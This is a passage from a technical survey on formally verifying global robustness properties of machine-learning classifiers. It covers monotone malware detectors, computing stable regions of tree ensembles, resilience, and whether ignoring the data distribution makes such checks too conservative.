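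Requiring monotonicity reduces performance very little here. XGBoost enforces it directly by controlling the order of the values on the two sides of each split, and its monotone versions perform almost as well as the standard ones. The logic ensembles lose more, so most of their loss comes from the training method. Monotonicity has so little effect because Chen and colleagues impose it on only 6 of the 15 account features, each in a direction that matches what they know about spammers, so an account with many followers can still look less suspicious.

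A property reduces a classifier's performance more when it limits features that carry much of the information. In the spam-link task, an attacker can easily change the number of mentions, hashtags and tweets, and the percentage of tweets with links. A tree ensemble trained without these four features detected only 79.9% of spam links. A classifier with the high-confidence property detected 97.6% because it can still use them, but it flagged more than three times as many benign links as the standard model.

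### Same labels, smaller scores

These rates do not show the smallest loss in performance that each property requires. Dividing all scores by a large number, which can make TwoSafe's proofs vacuous, leaves both rates unchanged but shrinks the differences between scores. If the number is large enough, the classifier satisfies stability and the small-neighbourhood property for any positive limit. Once no score reaches 3.89, it also satisfies high confidence and redundancy, because no detection counts as confident.

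The division does not affect monotonicity, so the monotone XGBoost account classifier could satisfy all five properties while keeping its rates of 86.7% and 2.7%, and it would be just as easy to evade as before.

The limits on scores are thus meaningful only if the scores still reflect how confident the classifier should be. The loss function used in training encourages this by penalising correct predictions made with low confidence, but does not ensure it. The cryptojacking detector trained for stability has a tolerance of 0.1 for each of its seven features, so no two of its scores can differ by more than 0.7. Since some pages score below 0, none can score above 0.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 67%. The detector satisfies the high-confidence property only because it never reaches the threshold of 98%.

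The same reasoning applies to the accuracy lost under a stricter tolerance. When Chen and colleagues reduced the stability constant for accounts from 8 to 4 and then to 2, the true-positive rate fell from 86.0% to 83.5% and then to 83.3%. Halving the original classifier's scores would have met the constant of 4 without lowering the true-positive rate. No rescaling can achieve monotonicity or zero tolerance, so the accuracy lost by enforcing them is easier to interpret.

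### When benign evidence cannot count

Monotonicity reduces performance much more in malware detectors that must resist any added content. Their score must never fall when a feature is added, so a harmless-looking feature cannot count in a program's favour. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) measured this loss on Android apps. They trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them monthly with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of malware detected with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect F1 is 100%.

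| Type of detector | F1 without monotonicity | F1 with monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5% | 23.6% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% |
| Neural network | 37.5% | 13.1% |
| MalSets | 48.1% | 38.4% |

The strongest attack added as many as 100 pieces of benign code to each malicious app. It evaded the three conventional detectors every time and the non-monotone version of MalSets 96.5% of the time, but it never evaded a monotone detector.

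MalSets, the detector that Herzog and colleagues propose, loses the smallest share of its F1. It converts the text of each feature into a list of numbers, which a neural network turns into 200 signals. For each signal, MalSets keeps the highest value across all the app's features. The score is a weighted sum of these maxima, with no negative weights. Adding a feature can never lower a maximum, so the neural network needs no monotonicity constraint. The conventional monotone network adds up contributions instead, so many weak signs of malware can look like one strong sign.

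The choice of features limits any monotone detector. If a benign app has all the features of a malicious one, the detector must give the benign app at least as high a score, so it cannot flag the malware without also flagging the benign app. Herzog and colleagues report that this affects 32% of malware when the detector uses a fixed list of 10,000 features, but only 3% when it can use every feature string.

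Whether monotonicity is worth the lower performance depends on how often attackers add content. When every malicious app was modified to evade detection, and the modified apps also entered the monthly updates, the non-monotone version of MalSets fell from 48.1% to 36.7% under one attack strategy and 30.3% under another. The monotone version stayed at 38.4% under both.

### Features that the attacker can lower

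Monotonicity protects a detector only if the attacker cannot lower the features. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, tested this on Windows programs with two sets of features. EMBER, a standard set of several thousand, includes the proportions of different bytes, which an attacker can lower by adding other bytes. For the other set, the researchers chose 40 features that are hard to lower automatically, such as the number of imported functions.

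They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random malicious program scores higher than a random benign one. They measured robustness as the share of 200 detected malware samples that none of eight attacks could disguise. For boosted trees, the results were:

| Features | Monotone | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | No | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER | Yes | 92.7% | 73.5% |
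| 40 chosen features | No | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 chosen features | Yes | 76.2% | 100% |

On EMBER, monotonicity reduced the AUC by 4.8 points and gave no extra protection. On the chosen features, robustness was 99.0% without monotonicity and guaranteed with it, but the AUC fell by 16.1 points. Most of the measured protection therefore came from the chosen features.

Better features can reduce this loss of accuracy. Gimenez and colleagues prove that any detector that resists a given set of changes can be rewritten as a monotone detector on suitably transformed features. For example, an attacker might replace calls to one file-creation function with calls to an equivalent one. The count for the original function falls, but the combined count stays the same, so a monotone detector can safely use it. Their method, ERDALT, learns such combinations from examples of attacks. On EMBER it reached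 an AUC of 93.0% and a robustness of 96.0%, compared with 87.4% and 71.5% for a monotone network without the combinations. ERDALT offers no guarantee against changes missing from its examples.

### Neural networks

Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, train neural networks whose decisions should not depend on sensitive features such as sex or race. They report that an earlier study tried to verify this property for 25 existing classifiers, found counterexamples for 19 and reached no answer for the other 6.

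One training method starts from a network that a verifier has already proved fair. Such a network is easier to obtain because it does not yet have to be accurate. On six datasets, the starting networks were between 55.6% and 75.55% accurate. During training, the algorithm randomly replaces some people's sensitive values, with a probability chosen so that the effects of those values on the network cancel out on average. The proof that training keeps the network fair covers only this average and small updates, so it is weaker than a check of the finished network. Deleting the sensitive features before training is a simpler way to guarantee fairness in this sense.

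Another approach limits a network's global Lipschitz constant during training. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) does this with separate constraints for each layer and describes the networks' accuracy on three image datasets as competitive.

Here too, the guarantee depends on the code that computes the bound. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found that existing programs for certifying globally robust networks could give false guarantees that an attacker can exploit. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that these programs included the reference implementation of Leino and colleagues' abstaining networks. One cause is a common algorithm that approaches a layer's Lipschitz constant from below. If it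 stops early, its estimate is too small, and the program certifies inputs that an attacker can still get misclassified. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement and proved that the program itself is correct.

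## Computing the region where a classifier is stable

When a classifier fails a global property, a verifier returns one counterexample pair, which does not show whether the classifier is unstable almost everywhere or only in a narrow band. Calzavara and colleagues consider stability over the whole feature space too strong a demand, so they compute a region where a tree-based classifier is stable, meaning that no permitted change to any input in the region alters its label.

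The analysis needs only the classifier and a description of the attacker. It uses no training or test data, so a developer can run it once and apply the result to any test set.

### Symbolic attacks

The analysis searches for unstable inputs and treats all the others as stable. There are infinitely many inputs, so it works with boxes, which restrict each feature to an interval. A symbolic attack has three parts:

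- a box of starting inputs,
- a box containing the inputs that the attacker can turn them into, and
- the cost of the change.

In the example tree, the attacker can change one feature by at most 1. Each change costs 1, and the budget is 1. One symbolic attack takes all inputs with 10 < x₁ ≤ 11 to the range 9 < x₁ ≤ 10 and costs 1. It covers the inputs the attacker can move from the right branch to the left. The analysis ignores changes that cross no threshold because they cannot affect a tree's label.

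### From the root to the leaves

At the root, the analysis starts with one symbolic attack that covers every input, unchanged, at cost 0. Suppose a node tests whether feature f is at most v, and the attacker can lower f by up to δ. Two groups of inputs can go left:

1. Inputs with f at most v go left without a change.
2. Inputs with f above v but at most v + δ go left if the attacker lowers f. The analysis adds the cost of changing f and drops this case if the total exceeds the budget.

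The rule for the right branch is symmetric. If the attacker has already changed f at an earlier node, the change is not counted again when a later node tests f.

In the example tree, inputs can arrive at leaf 3 in three ways:

| Starting inputs | Inputs after the change | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 10 and x₂ ≤ 5 | The same | 0 |
| x₁ ≤ 10 and 5 < x₂ ≤ 6 | x₁ ≤ 10 and 4 < x₂ ≤ 5 | 1 |
| 10 < x₁ ≤ 11 and x₂ ≤ 5 | 9 < x₁ ≤ 10 and x₂ ≤ 5 | 1 |

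An input just above both thresholds, such as (10.5, 5.5), is missing because the attacker would have to change both features.

### Comparing the leaves

An input is unstable if the attacker can move it from the leaf it reaches unchanged to a leaf with a different label. The analysis therefore searches each pair of leaves with different labels for starting inputs that belong to a cost-0 attack in the first leaf and a positive-cost attack in the second.

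For example, inputs reach leaf 4 unchanged if x₁ ≤ 10 and x₂ > 5. The attacker can push inputs into leaf 6 at cost 1 if 9 < x₁ ≤ 10 and x₂ ≤ 8. Inputs with 9 < x₁ ≤ 10 and 5 < x₂ ≤ 8 satisfy both conditions, so this box is unstable.

The full comparison gives six unstable boxes. The last column shows the area of each box within the window 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 20, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 10.

| Original leaf | x₁ | x₂ | Leaf after the attack | Area |
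|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | at most 10 | above 4, at most 5 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | at most 10 | above 5, at most 6 | 3 | 10 |
| 4 | above 9, at most 10 | above 5, at most 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | above 10, at most 11 | above 5, at most 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | above 10 | above 7, at most 8 | 7 | 10 |
| 7 | above 10 | above 8, at most 9 | 6 | 10 |

The areas add up to 46, but the two boxes for leaf 4 overlap in a square of area 1, and so do the two boxes for leaf 6. The unstable boxes therefore cover 44 of the window's 200 units, or 22%, and the tree is stable on the other 156.

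This agrees with the earlier checks by hand. The unstable inputs (8, 6) and (12, 7.1) are in the second and fifth boxes, while the stable input (12, 7) is in none of them.

The 22% figure depends on the window. If x₂ ran from 0 to 20 instead, the same boxes would cover 11%. The probability that an input encountered in use is unstable depends on the data distribution, so neither percentage measures it.

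### The guarantee for a single tree

Calzavara and colleagues prove that the analysis is sound. Let U be the set of symbolic attacks it returns for a tree t. Their first theorem states:

for every input x and every z in A(x): if t(z) ≠ t(x), then U contains an attack whose starting box contains x and whose second box contains z

Therefore, no unstable input can lie outside the starting boxes. The proof first shows, by induction on tree depth, that each node's list covers every way an input can reach that node, at the lowest possible cost. If an input x is unstable, some altered version z of it has a different label. The input x reaches its own leaf at cost 0, and z reaches a leaf with another label at a positive cost. Both attacks have x in their starting boxes, so comparing the leaves finds the overlap.

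The theorem allows false alarms, meaning stable inputs inside the reported boxes. Calzavara and colleagues conjecture that every box reported for a single tree contains at least one unstable input. For the example tree, every input in the six boxes is unstable, so the area of 44 is exact.

### Splitting boxes for an ensemble

The analysis also covers ensembles that choose a label by majority vote. An ensemble's label can change only if at least one tree's label changes, so the analysis starts with the symbolic attacks of all the individual trees as candidates.

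For each candidate, it works out which labels the ensemble could give in the starting box and in the second box. If more than half the trees give the same label throughout a box, that label is certain. Otherwise, both labels are possible. There are then three cases:

- If the same label is certain in both boxes, the analysis discards the candidate.
- If different labels are certain in the two boxes, it keeps the candidate as unstable.
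- In all other cases, it splits the starting box and examines the pieces.

Three trees with one test each show how this works. The first votes +1 if x₁ > 10, the second if x₂ ≤ 5 and the third if x₂ ≤ 8, and each otherwise votes −1. Their majority vote gives every input the same label as the example tree. Suppose the attacker can change only x₁, by up to 1. The first tree supplies a candidate that starts with 9 < x₁ ≤ 10 and ends with 10 < x₁ ≤ 11, for any x₂. The analysis proceeds as follows:

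1. The votes of the second and third trees depend on x₂, so both labels are possible, and the analysis splits the box at x₂ = 5.
2. If x₂ ≤ 5, the second and third trees both vote +1. The first tree cannot change the result, so the analysis discards this piece.
3. If x₂ > 5, the second tree votes −1 but the third tree's vote is still open, so the analysis splits the piece at x₂ = 8.
4. If x₂ > 8, the second and third trees both vote −1, and the analysis discards this piece too.
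5. If 5 < x₂ ≤ 8, the second and third votes cancel out. The first tree decides, and its vote changes from −1 to +1, so this piece is unstable.

The remaining piece is the third box in the table above.

The second soundness theorem gives the same guarantee for ensembles as the first does for trees, if the labels computed for a box include every label that the ensemble gives there and splitting doesn't lose any pair of a starting input and a permitted change. The proof shows that each successful attack is initially covered by at least one candidate, and that none of the three cases removes this coverage. A developer can therefore stop the analysis at any time and count all remaining candidates as unstable. The computed stable region may then be too small, but it never contains an unstable input.

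Ensembles can produce false alarms even if the analysis runs to the end. When it splits a box, the analysis recomputes the second box by allowing the maximum shift in every feature, even if the attacker may change only one. Suppose the attacker of the three voting trees may change either feature, but not both. The analysis then wrongly reports two unit squares, one with 10 < x₁ ≤ 11 and 4 < x₂ ≤ 5 and the other with 9 < x₁ ≤ 10 and 8 < x₂ ≤ 9, where the label changes only if both features change. No further split removes these squares, so the reported area is 46 instead of the correct 44.

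### Resilience

The stable region can show whether a robust test input is close to unstable ones. Calzavara and colleagues give each test input x a neighbourhood N(x), the set of inputs that might have been sampled in its place. In their experiments, it contains everything within an l∞ distance ε. A classifier is resilient at x if two conditions hold:

- It is robust at x, so its label there is correct and stable.
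- It is stable at every input in N(x).

The second condition requires only stability because the correct labels of the neighbours are unknown.

The classifier is resilient at x exactly when it is robust at x and N(x) lies inside the stable region S. Any existing robustness verifier can check that the classifier is robust at x. To check that N(x) lies inside S, a program checks that N(x) does not overlap any unstable box. If the analysis has found only part of S, this test may reject a resilient input but never accepts one that is not resilient.

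Let ε = 0.5 and assume that +1 is the correct label for both (12, 7) and (12, 6.5). The example tree is robust at (12, 7) but not resilient, because the neighbourhood extends into an unstable box, reaching x₂ = 7.5. The tree is resilient at (12, 6.5), where the neighbourhood covers x₁ from 11.5 to 12.5 and x₂ from 6 to 7.

Calzavara and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two similar test sets of ten inputs for this tree, using a slightly different attacker. Accuracy is 90% on both sets. Robustness is 70% on one and 40% on the other, whereas resilience is 40% on both.

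Resilience is still tied to the test inputs, as Calzavara and colleagues acknowledge. When the attacker can shift every feature by up to δ, resilience is equivalent to ordinary robustness with a larger permitted change. Suppose the classifier is resilient at x. We can move from x to any neighbour in steps of at most δ without leaving N(x), and stability keeps the label the same at each step. One more step of δ beyond the neighbourhood cannot change the label either, so the classifier is robust at x for a distance of ε + δ. The converse follows from the definitions.

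A verifier for single inputs can thus check resilience without a stable region. This also works for the attacker in the experiments, who can change only one feature, if the verifier lets one feature move by ε + δ and the others by ε. With a stable region, however, one analysis covers any number of inputs and any value of ε.

### Abstaining outside the stable region

A stable region can also turn an existing classifier g into a globally robust one. The new classifier returns g(x) if x is inside the computed region and otherwise abstains by returning ⊥. If it abstains on neither x nor a permitted change z of x, the two labels must be equal because g is stable at x. Leino and colleagues obtain the same guarantee from Lipschitz bounds, but this construction does not require retraining the classifier.

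The example tree would abstain on 44 of the 200 units of area, which is more than necessary. As with Lipschitz bounds, stability under changes half as large is enough. Repeating the analysis with changes of up to 0.5 reduces the unstable area to 22.5.

On real data, abstention can greatly reduce the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. If the Cod-RNA tree of depth 5 abstained wherever the analysis could not prove stability under the full permitted change, that share would fall from 87.4% to 43.3%.

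### Resampled test sets

In the 2022 journal version of their work, Calzavara and colleagues used four public datasets: diabetes, Cod-RNA, breast-cancer and Sensorless. To find out how much measured robustness depends on the choice of test inputs, they created 100 new test sets by replacing each test input with a random member of its neighbourhood. They kept only cases in which accuracy stayed roughly the same. The classifiers were ensembles of seven trees, and the attacker could change one feature.

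For the standard breast-cancer ensemble with ε = 0.07, robustness ranged from 90.4% to 95.6% across test sets. Accuracy was 94.1% on the test set with the lowest robustness and 95.6% on the one with the highest. The robustness of ensembles trained with TREANT also varied by up to about six points.

The breast-cancer result is weak evidence because the test set contains only about 137 inputs. The 5.2-point range corresponds to about seven inputs. Sampling error is of similar size, since a 95% confidence interval for a share near 93% extends about 4.4 points in each direction.

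Cod-RNA has about 11,900 test inputs, so chance matters much less. With ε = 0.04, the standard ensemble's robustness ranged from 65.0% to 68.6%, with corresponding accuracies of 76.8% and 77.5%. Two independent samples of this size from the same distribution would rarely differ in robustness by more than about 1.2 points, so the random replacements probably changed the distribution, for example by moving inputs to places where real data are rarer. If so, the difference in robustness reflects sensitivity to small shifts in the data rather than an unlucky sample.

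### Robust but not resilient

The stable region gives a lower bound on resilience, because the analysis may miss stable inputs. The resampled test sets give an upper bound. Calzavara and colleagues counted a test input as a failure if any of its sampled replacements was not robust, since the classifier cannot be resilient at that input. The table gives some of their results, with ε = 0.01 for Cod-RNA, 0.05 for breast-cancer and 0.03 for Sensorless.

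| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy | Robustness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cod-RNA | Standard tree, depth 5 | 87.4% | 43.3% | 33.0–33.4% |
| Cod-RNA | TREANT tree, depth 5 | 81.0% | 70.3% | 64.1–64.3% |
| Cod-RNA | 7 standard trees | 77.5% | 68.6% | 61.2–64.0% |
| Breast-cancer | Standard tree, depth 5 | 95.6% | 91.1% | 87.4% |
| Breast-cancer | TREANT tree, depth 5 | 95.6% | 94.1% | 79.3% |
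| Breast-cancer | 7 standard trees | 94.8% | 92.6% | 88.1–92.6% |
| Sensorless | Standard tree, depth 5 | 100% | 93.3% | 39.9–40.1% |
| Sensorless | 7 standard trees | 100% | 98.5% | 91.2–93.5% |

The gap is largest for the Sensorless tree, which is robust at 93.3% of the test inputs but resilient at only about 40%. Most of its robust test inputs are therefore within 0.03 of an unstable input.

Measuring resilience can also change which classifier looks better. On the breast-cancer dataset, the TREANT tree is more robust than the standard tree but less resilient, so a developer who looked only at robustness would choose the tree that fails more often after small shifts in the inputs.

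The bounds are close for single trees but not always for ensembles. For the seven breast-cancer trees, the upper bound equals the robustness, so the experiment does not show any gap between robustness and resilience.

All these figures depend on ε, which Calzavara and colleagues chose by hand for each dataset. A larger ε can only lower resilience, so a developer can make a classifier look worse by increasing ε or bring its resilience closer to its robustness by reducing it. For one diabetes ensemble, Calzavara and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 0.05 and found that the bounds stayed within two points of each other. This suggests that the estimate is accurate, but it does not help a developer decide which ε represents realistic variation in the data.

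### How far the analysis scales

The analysis took less than a second for single trees of depth up to 15 trained on the diabetes data. For ensembles of depth-3 trees, it took seconds with nine trees but about 16 minutes with 17, using 20 parallel threads. With 17 trees, the estimates of robustness and resilience stopped improving much after about 120 rounds of splitting, so a developer can stop early with little effect on the estimates. Letting the attacker change more features increased the time less than adding trees did. With 11 trees, the time rose from about 12 seconds for one feature to about 40 seconds for five.

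These are small models, and the analysis does not cover boosted ensembles, which add up scores instead of counting votes. Calzavara and colleagues report that preliminary experiments on MNIST, which has 784 features, suggest the analysis can be hard to scale. Like sensitivity, robustness is NP-hard to verify for tree ensembles, even at one input.

Tree ensembles can be trained in a way that makes them easier to verify. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) describes "large-spread" ensembles, whose thresholds are so far apart that changing a feature can affect at most one tree. A verifier can then analyse the trees separately and combine the results. The paper's verifier, CARVE, computes exact robustness in about one second per input with 1 GB of memory. Large-spread ensembles lose some accuracy, although in several cases they were as accurate as ordinary ones.

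The definition in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) requires thresholds on the same feature in different trees to be more than 2k apart if the attacker can shift that feature by k. The three voting trees meet this condition for k = 1, because their two thresholds on x₂ are 3 apart. CARVE checks single inputs and does not compute a stable region. But for an attacker who can shift every feature by up to δ, it could also check resilience if the thresholds are more than 2(ε + δ) apart.

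Naik and colleagues count unstable regions without listing them. Each region is a cell formed by dividing the feature space at the ensemble's thresholds. The example tree has six cells, and changing x₁ can alter the label in two of them, where x₂ is between 5 and 8. The unstable share of the cells can differ from the unstable share of the area. Here, the two unstable cells are a third of the cells but cover 30% of the area in the window used above.

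Their program, XCount, estimates the count to within a chosen error with a chosen probability, which they set to 10% and 90% in their experiments. They tried 3,194 problems on ensembles of 10 to 100 trees, with limits of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. XCount solved 1,552, and the best existing counting program solved 721. XCount solved fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 thresholds.

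### Describing the region in words

A long list of boxes is hard to read, even if it is correct. In *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2022) turn the stable region into short conditions that a human auditor can check. They apply this to fairness, where the "attacker" can set protected attributes, such as sex, to any value but cannot change anything else. Within the stable region, these attributes cannot affect the decision.

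Computing the stable region gives more information than a yes-or-no check. They report that an earlier verifier, which accepted a model only if sensitive features never affected its decisions, proved 2 of 40 models fair. A stable region can still identify groups of people whom an otherwise unfair model treats equally.

Cutting one box out of a space with d features can leave up to 2d pieces, and repeating this for many boxes soon produces too many pieces to handle. The method therefore builds conditions from simple comparisons:

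1. It lists single comparisons, such as x₂ ≤ 5, using the edges of the unstable boxes.
2. It accepts each comparison that describes only inputs outside all the boxes.
3. It joins the remaining comparisons with "and", first in pairs and then in larger groups, and tests each combination in the same way.

If x₁ is the protected attribute in the example tree, the unstable boxes cover all inputs with 5 < x₂ ≤ 8. Two conditions, x₂ ≤ 5 and x₂ > 8, describe the whole stable region. For the original attacker, who can change either feature by at most 1, an input is stable if it meets any of these six conditions:

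- x₂ ≤ 4
- x₂ > 9
- x₁ ≤ 9 and x₂ > 6
- x₁ ≤ 10 and x₂ > 8
- x₁ > 11 and x₂ ≤ 7
- x₁ > 10 and x₂ ≤ 5

Every accepted condition is sound, even if the search stops early. If the search finishes, the conditions cover everything outside the unstable boxes, but they still exclude any false alarms inside those boxes.

Calzavara and colleagues tested the method on random forests with sex as the protected attribute. For forests of 13 trees with depth up to 6, six rounds took about 30 minutes on the Adult dataset, five minutes on the German credit dataset, and 13 seconds on the Health dataset. On Adult and Health, ten conditions were enough to prove equal treatment for around 90% of the test inputs.

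They also compared the share of test inputs that fall inside the unstable boxes with the share of 100,000 random inputs that do. The table gives the results for forests of five trees.

| Dataset | Maximum depth | Test inputs in unstable boxes | Random inputs in unstable boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5 | 0.3% | 34.8% |
| Adult | 6 | 0.4% | 11.3% |
| German | 5 | 23.0% | 34.9% |
| Health | 5 | 0.8% | 2.7% |

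For the first Adult forest, the unstable boxes contain more than a third of the random inputs but almost none of the test inputs. The deeper forest's boxes contain a third as many random inputs but slightly more test inputs. The size of an unstable region therefore poorly predicts how often a classifier will receive an input from it.

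## The argument that ignoring the data distribution is too conservative

Requiring stability at every input would reject the first Adult forest because of a region that contains almost none of the test inputs. Calzavara and colleagues had already made a similar general objection to the global properties of Chen and colleagues, calling it "a sound yet overly conservative choice in the ML setting" to ignore the data distribution.

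### The premises

Calzavara and colleagues make the argument in a few sentences and leave part of it unstated. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. A guarantee matters only for inputs that the classifier will meet.
2. A global property treats all violations equally, so a single violation anywhere makes it false.
3. Training fits a classifier to the data and leaves its behaviour unconstrained where there are none, so violations are likely there.
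4. A useful classifier will therefore fail the property, unless its developer makes it give up features that it needs.

If all four are true, global properties reject good classifiers, or make them worse, to prevent failures that never happen.

Calzavara and colleagues give two reasons for the last premise. They argue that stability over the whole feature space essentially prevents a classifier from using the features an attacker can change. They also say that in Chen and colleagues' own experiments, only the models trained for stability could be shown to have it.

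### A tree that fails only where there are no data

The example tree shows the argument at its strongest. As before, the attacker can change one feature by at most 1, which makes 22% of the window in the previous section unstable. Suppose the data form two clusters of equal size, each spread evenly over a rectangle:

- In the left cluster, x₁ is between 2 and 6 and x₂ is between 7 and 9. The tree labels all of it −1.
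- In the right cluster, x₁ is between 13 and 17 and x₂ is between 2 and 5. The tree labels all of it +1.

To change a label in the left cluster, the attacker would have to lower x₂ to 5 or raise x₁ above 10. The attacker can do neither, because x₂ is at least 7 and x₁ is at most 6. In the right cluster, the attacker would have to raise x₂ from at most 5 to above 8, which is also too large a change. The probability of receiving an unstable input is therefore zero.

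The global statement that no permitted change alters any label is still false, because the attacker can turn (8, 6) into (8, 5). Different thresholds would not help, since every classifier with two labels on these features is unstable somewhere. A developer who required the global statement to hold would have to discard a tree that this attacker cannot fool on these data.

If we now raise the right cluster by 3, its x₂ values lie between 5 and 8. The tree and its unstable boxes stay the same, and the tree still labels the whole cluster +1. But x₂ is now above 7 in a third of the cluster, where a change of 1 can take it past 8. For example, the attacker can turn (15, 7.5) into (15, 8.5), which the tree labels −1. One sixth of all the data are now unstable.

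The share of unstable points also depends on what the attacker can change. If the attacker can set x₂ to any value, every point in the original two clusters is unstable, because setting x₂ to 5 changes the label of every point in the left cluster and setting it to 9 does the same in the right one. If the attacker can change only x₁, but to any value, a quarter of the data are unstable: the half of the left cluster where x₂ is at most 8.

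Empty space around the data thus protects against small changes but not against unlimited ones. This weakens the argument as a criticism of Chen and colleagues' stability property, which allows unlimited changes to the chosen features. The attacker has to start from an input that occurs, but the altered input need not resemble any data.

### False alarms and harmless violations

A check can be too conservative for two reasons. One is that the verifier may be too imprecise to prove a true property, as when the ensemble analysis wrongly reported two squares as unstable. A more precise method would remove such false alarms.

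Alternatively, the property may be too strong. The counterexample is then real, but nobody needs the classifier to behave differently there. A more precise verifier cannot help, because it will only confirm the violation. Calzavara and colleagues raise this kind of objection. In the two-cluster example, the classifier really does assign different labels to (8, 6) and (8, 5).

*False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, by Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, found that harmless counterexamples also occur in ordinary local robustness. Some handwritten digits look like both a 0 and a 6, so a network that switches from one to the other after a small change has not clearly made a mistake. Afzal and colleagues ran nine other networks on each image and counted a label as acceptable if at least three of them gave it. For one MNIST network, the verifier α,β-CROWN found 695 counterexamples,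 of which 48 (6.9%) had an acceptable label. The count rose to 79 after the researchers corrected these judgements by eye.

They then kept the verifier and changed the property, so that a label counted as a violation only if it was unacceptable for the original image. This change alone reduced the harmless counterexamples to 22 of 682 and raised the number of images with a proof from 294 to 307.

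The same two checks work for a global counterexample. Running the classifier on both inputs shows whether the violation is real, and someone who knows the field can judge whether it matters.

### When the data change

Chen and colleagues reject the premise that only the inputs a classifier will receive matter, because in security nobody knows which inputs those will be. In the two-cluster example, an evaluation before the shift would have correctly found no unstable inputs, but that result would have been useless a month later if the right cluster had risen by 3 by then.

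Calzavara and colleagues can reply that resilience provides a margin. In the original clusters, the tree is stable throughout the neighbourhood of every point for any ε below 1. This margin covers any change in the data that moves each input by less than 1 in each feature, but it does not cover the shift of 3, and a developer has to guess in advance how far the data will move. Some shifts are also not small, since a new family of malware can differ from older ones in many features at once.

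A better reply is that the stable region stays valid when the data distribution shifts, because it was computed without data. The developer can track what share of each month's new inputs falls in the unstable boxes. After the shift, that share would rise from zero to about one in six, revealing the problem without a new analysis. But this check works only after the inputs have arrived, so it suits a spam filter better than a system whose first failure would be a disaster.

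Very rare inputs can also matter without any distribution shift. A filter that checks a hundred million messages daily receives a one-in-a-million message about a hundred times a day. A widely used classifier will therefore receive inputs from more of the feature space than one that makes a few decisions a week.

### When an attacker chooses the inputs

Chen and colleagues' strongest objection is that a probability distribution describes ordinary use, while an attacker who finds a weak spot can submit inputs from it every time. Every attack may therefore come from a region that ordinary users never reach. Using a larger test set does not solve this problem.

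However, there are two kinds of attacker. One alters malware or a spam account they already have. If the detector's test data represent such material well, the share of unstable test inputs fairly estimates how often this attacker will succeed. The other also chooses the starting point, for example by writing many programs and keeping the one that is easiest to disguise. Because this attacker needs only one suitable program, the share of unstable inputs is then of little use to the defender.

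Even a global property protects only partly against the second kind of attacker. It guarantees that cheap changes will not help, whatever the starting program, but not that the detector recognises the program in the first place. If this attacker finds malware that the detector already labels "benign", they do not need to disguise it, and stability only keeps the wrong label in place.

Attackers are also limited to inputs that can exist. Chen and colleagues use one feature for the links in an account's tweets and another for the distinct links. If both count links per tweet, the second can never exceed the first. The constraints they describe for their verifier do not exclude accounts that break this rule, so a counterexample could contain an account that no attacker could create.

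A verifier can exclude impossible inputs without using the data distribution, for example by adding the condition that the number of distinct links cannot exceed the total number of links. That condition would still hold after the data shift. An input absent from the data may be impossible or only rare. The argument of Calzavara and colleagues holds for impossible inputs under any threat, but it holds for rare ones only if the defender knows that they will stay rare.

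### When nobody knows the distribution

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* supports both sides. In it, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) define the data manifold as the inputs that a network will encounter in operation, usually a small part of the input space. They argue that there is no reason to require any particular behaviour elsewhere, so specifications should cover only the manifold. This is the first premise of the argument, in a stronger form than Calzavara and colleagues give it. But their definition refers to normal operation, which leaves out attackers.

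They add that in most cases the manifold has "no precise mathematical definition". The usual substitute is a collection of small regions around the training inputs. New inputs can fall between these regions, which was the original complaint about local robustness. In the two-cluster example, the clusters have a combined area of 20. A hundred data points, each with a square neighbourhood extending 0.1 in every direction, cover at most 4 of that. With hundreds of features, the covered share would normally be far smaller.

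For some purposes, a developer can use a sample from the data distribution instead of a formula for it. If the developer draws 300 independent inputs and the classifier is stable at all of them, the probability of an unstable input is below 1% with 95% confidence, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is less than 0.05. This calculation is valid only while new inputs come from the same distribution as the sample, so it addresses the objection that the distribution is unknown but not the objection that it changes.

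### Whether useful classifiers have to fail

The experiments that Calzavara and colleagues cite show that ordinary training rarely produces stability, not that useful classifiers must lack it. Chen and colleagues trained an account classifier for stability, and it was almost as accurate as the standard model.

Five other classifiers also satisfied stability, although Chen and colleagues had trained each of them for high confidence, redundancy or the small neighbourhood instead. The claim about "only the models trained for stability" is therefore too narrow. This is not evidence that stability arises by accident, because all of these properties restrict how scores can change.

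The other ground, that stability forces a classifier to ignore the features in F, is strictly true only when the tolerance is zero. A classifier can still use them under a positive tolerance or the high-confidence property. The spam-link classifier trained for high confidence detected far more spam links than a tree ensemble that did not use the low-cost features.

Calzavara and colleagues could answer that these classifiers passed because the limits were loose. For Twitter accounts, a tolerance of 8 rules out only the most extreme changes of label. This is a fair reply, but it changes the original objection, which was that global properties are too strict. A property with a loose tolerance may be too weak, in which case knowing the distribution would not make it more useful.

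### Violations that expose a fault

Lateral spreading is sideways ground movement, usually towards a river bank or another open edge, when an earthquake makes wet soil behave like a liquid. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar (2026) trained models to predict it from four features: groundwater depth, distance to the nearest open edge, slope, and peak ground acceleration, which measures the strength of shaking. The data cover 7,291 sites in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. An XGBoost model with 100 trees classified 82.5% of the test sites correctly.

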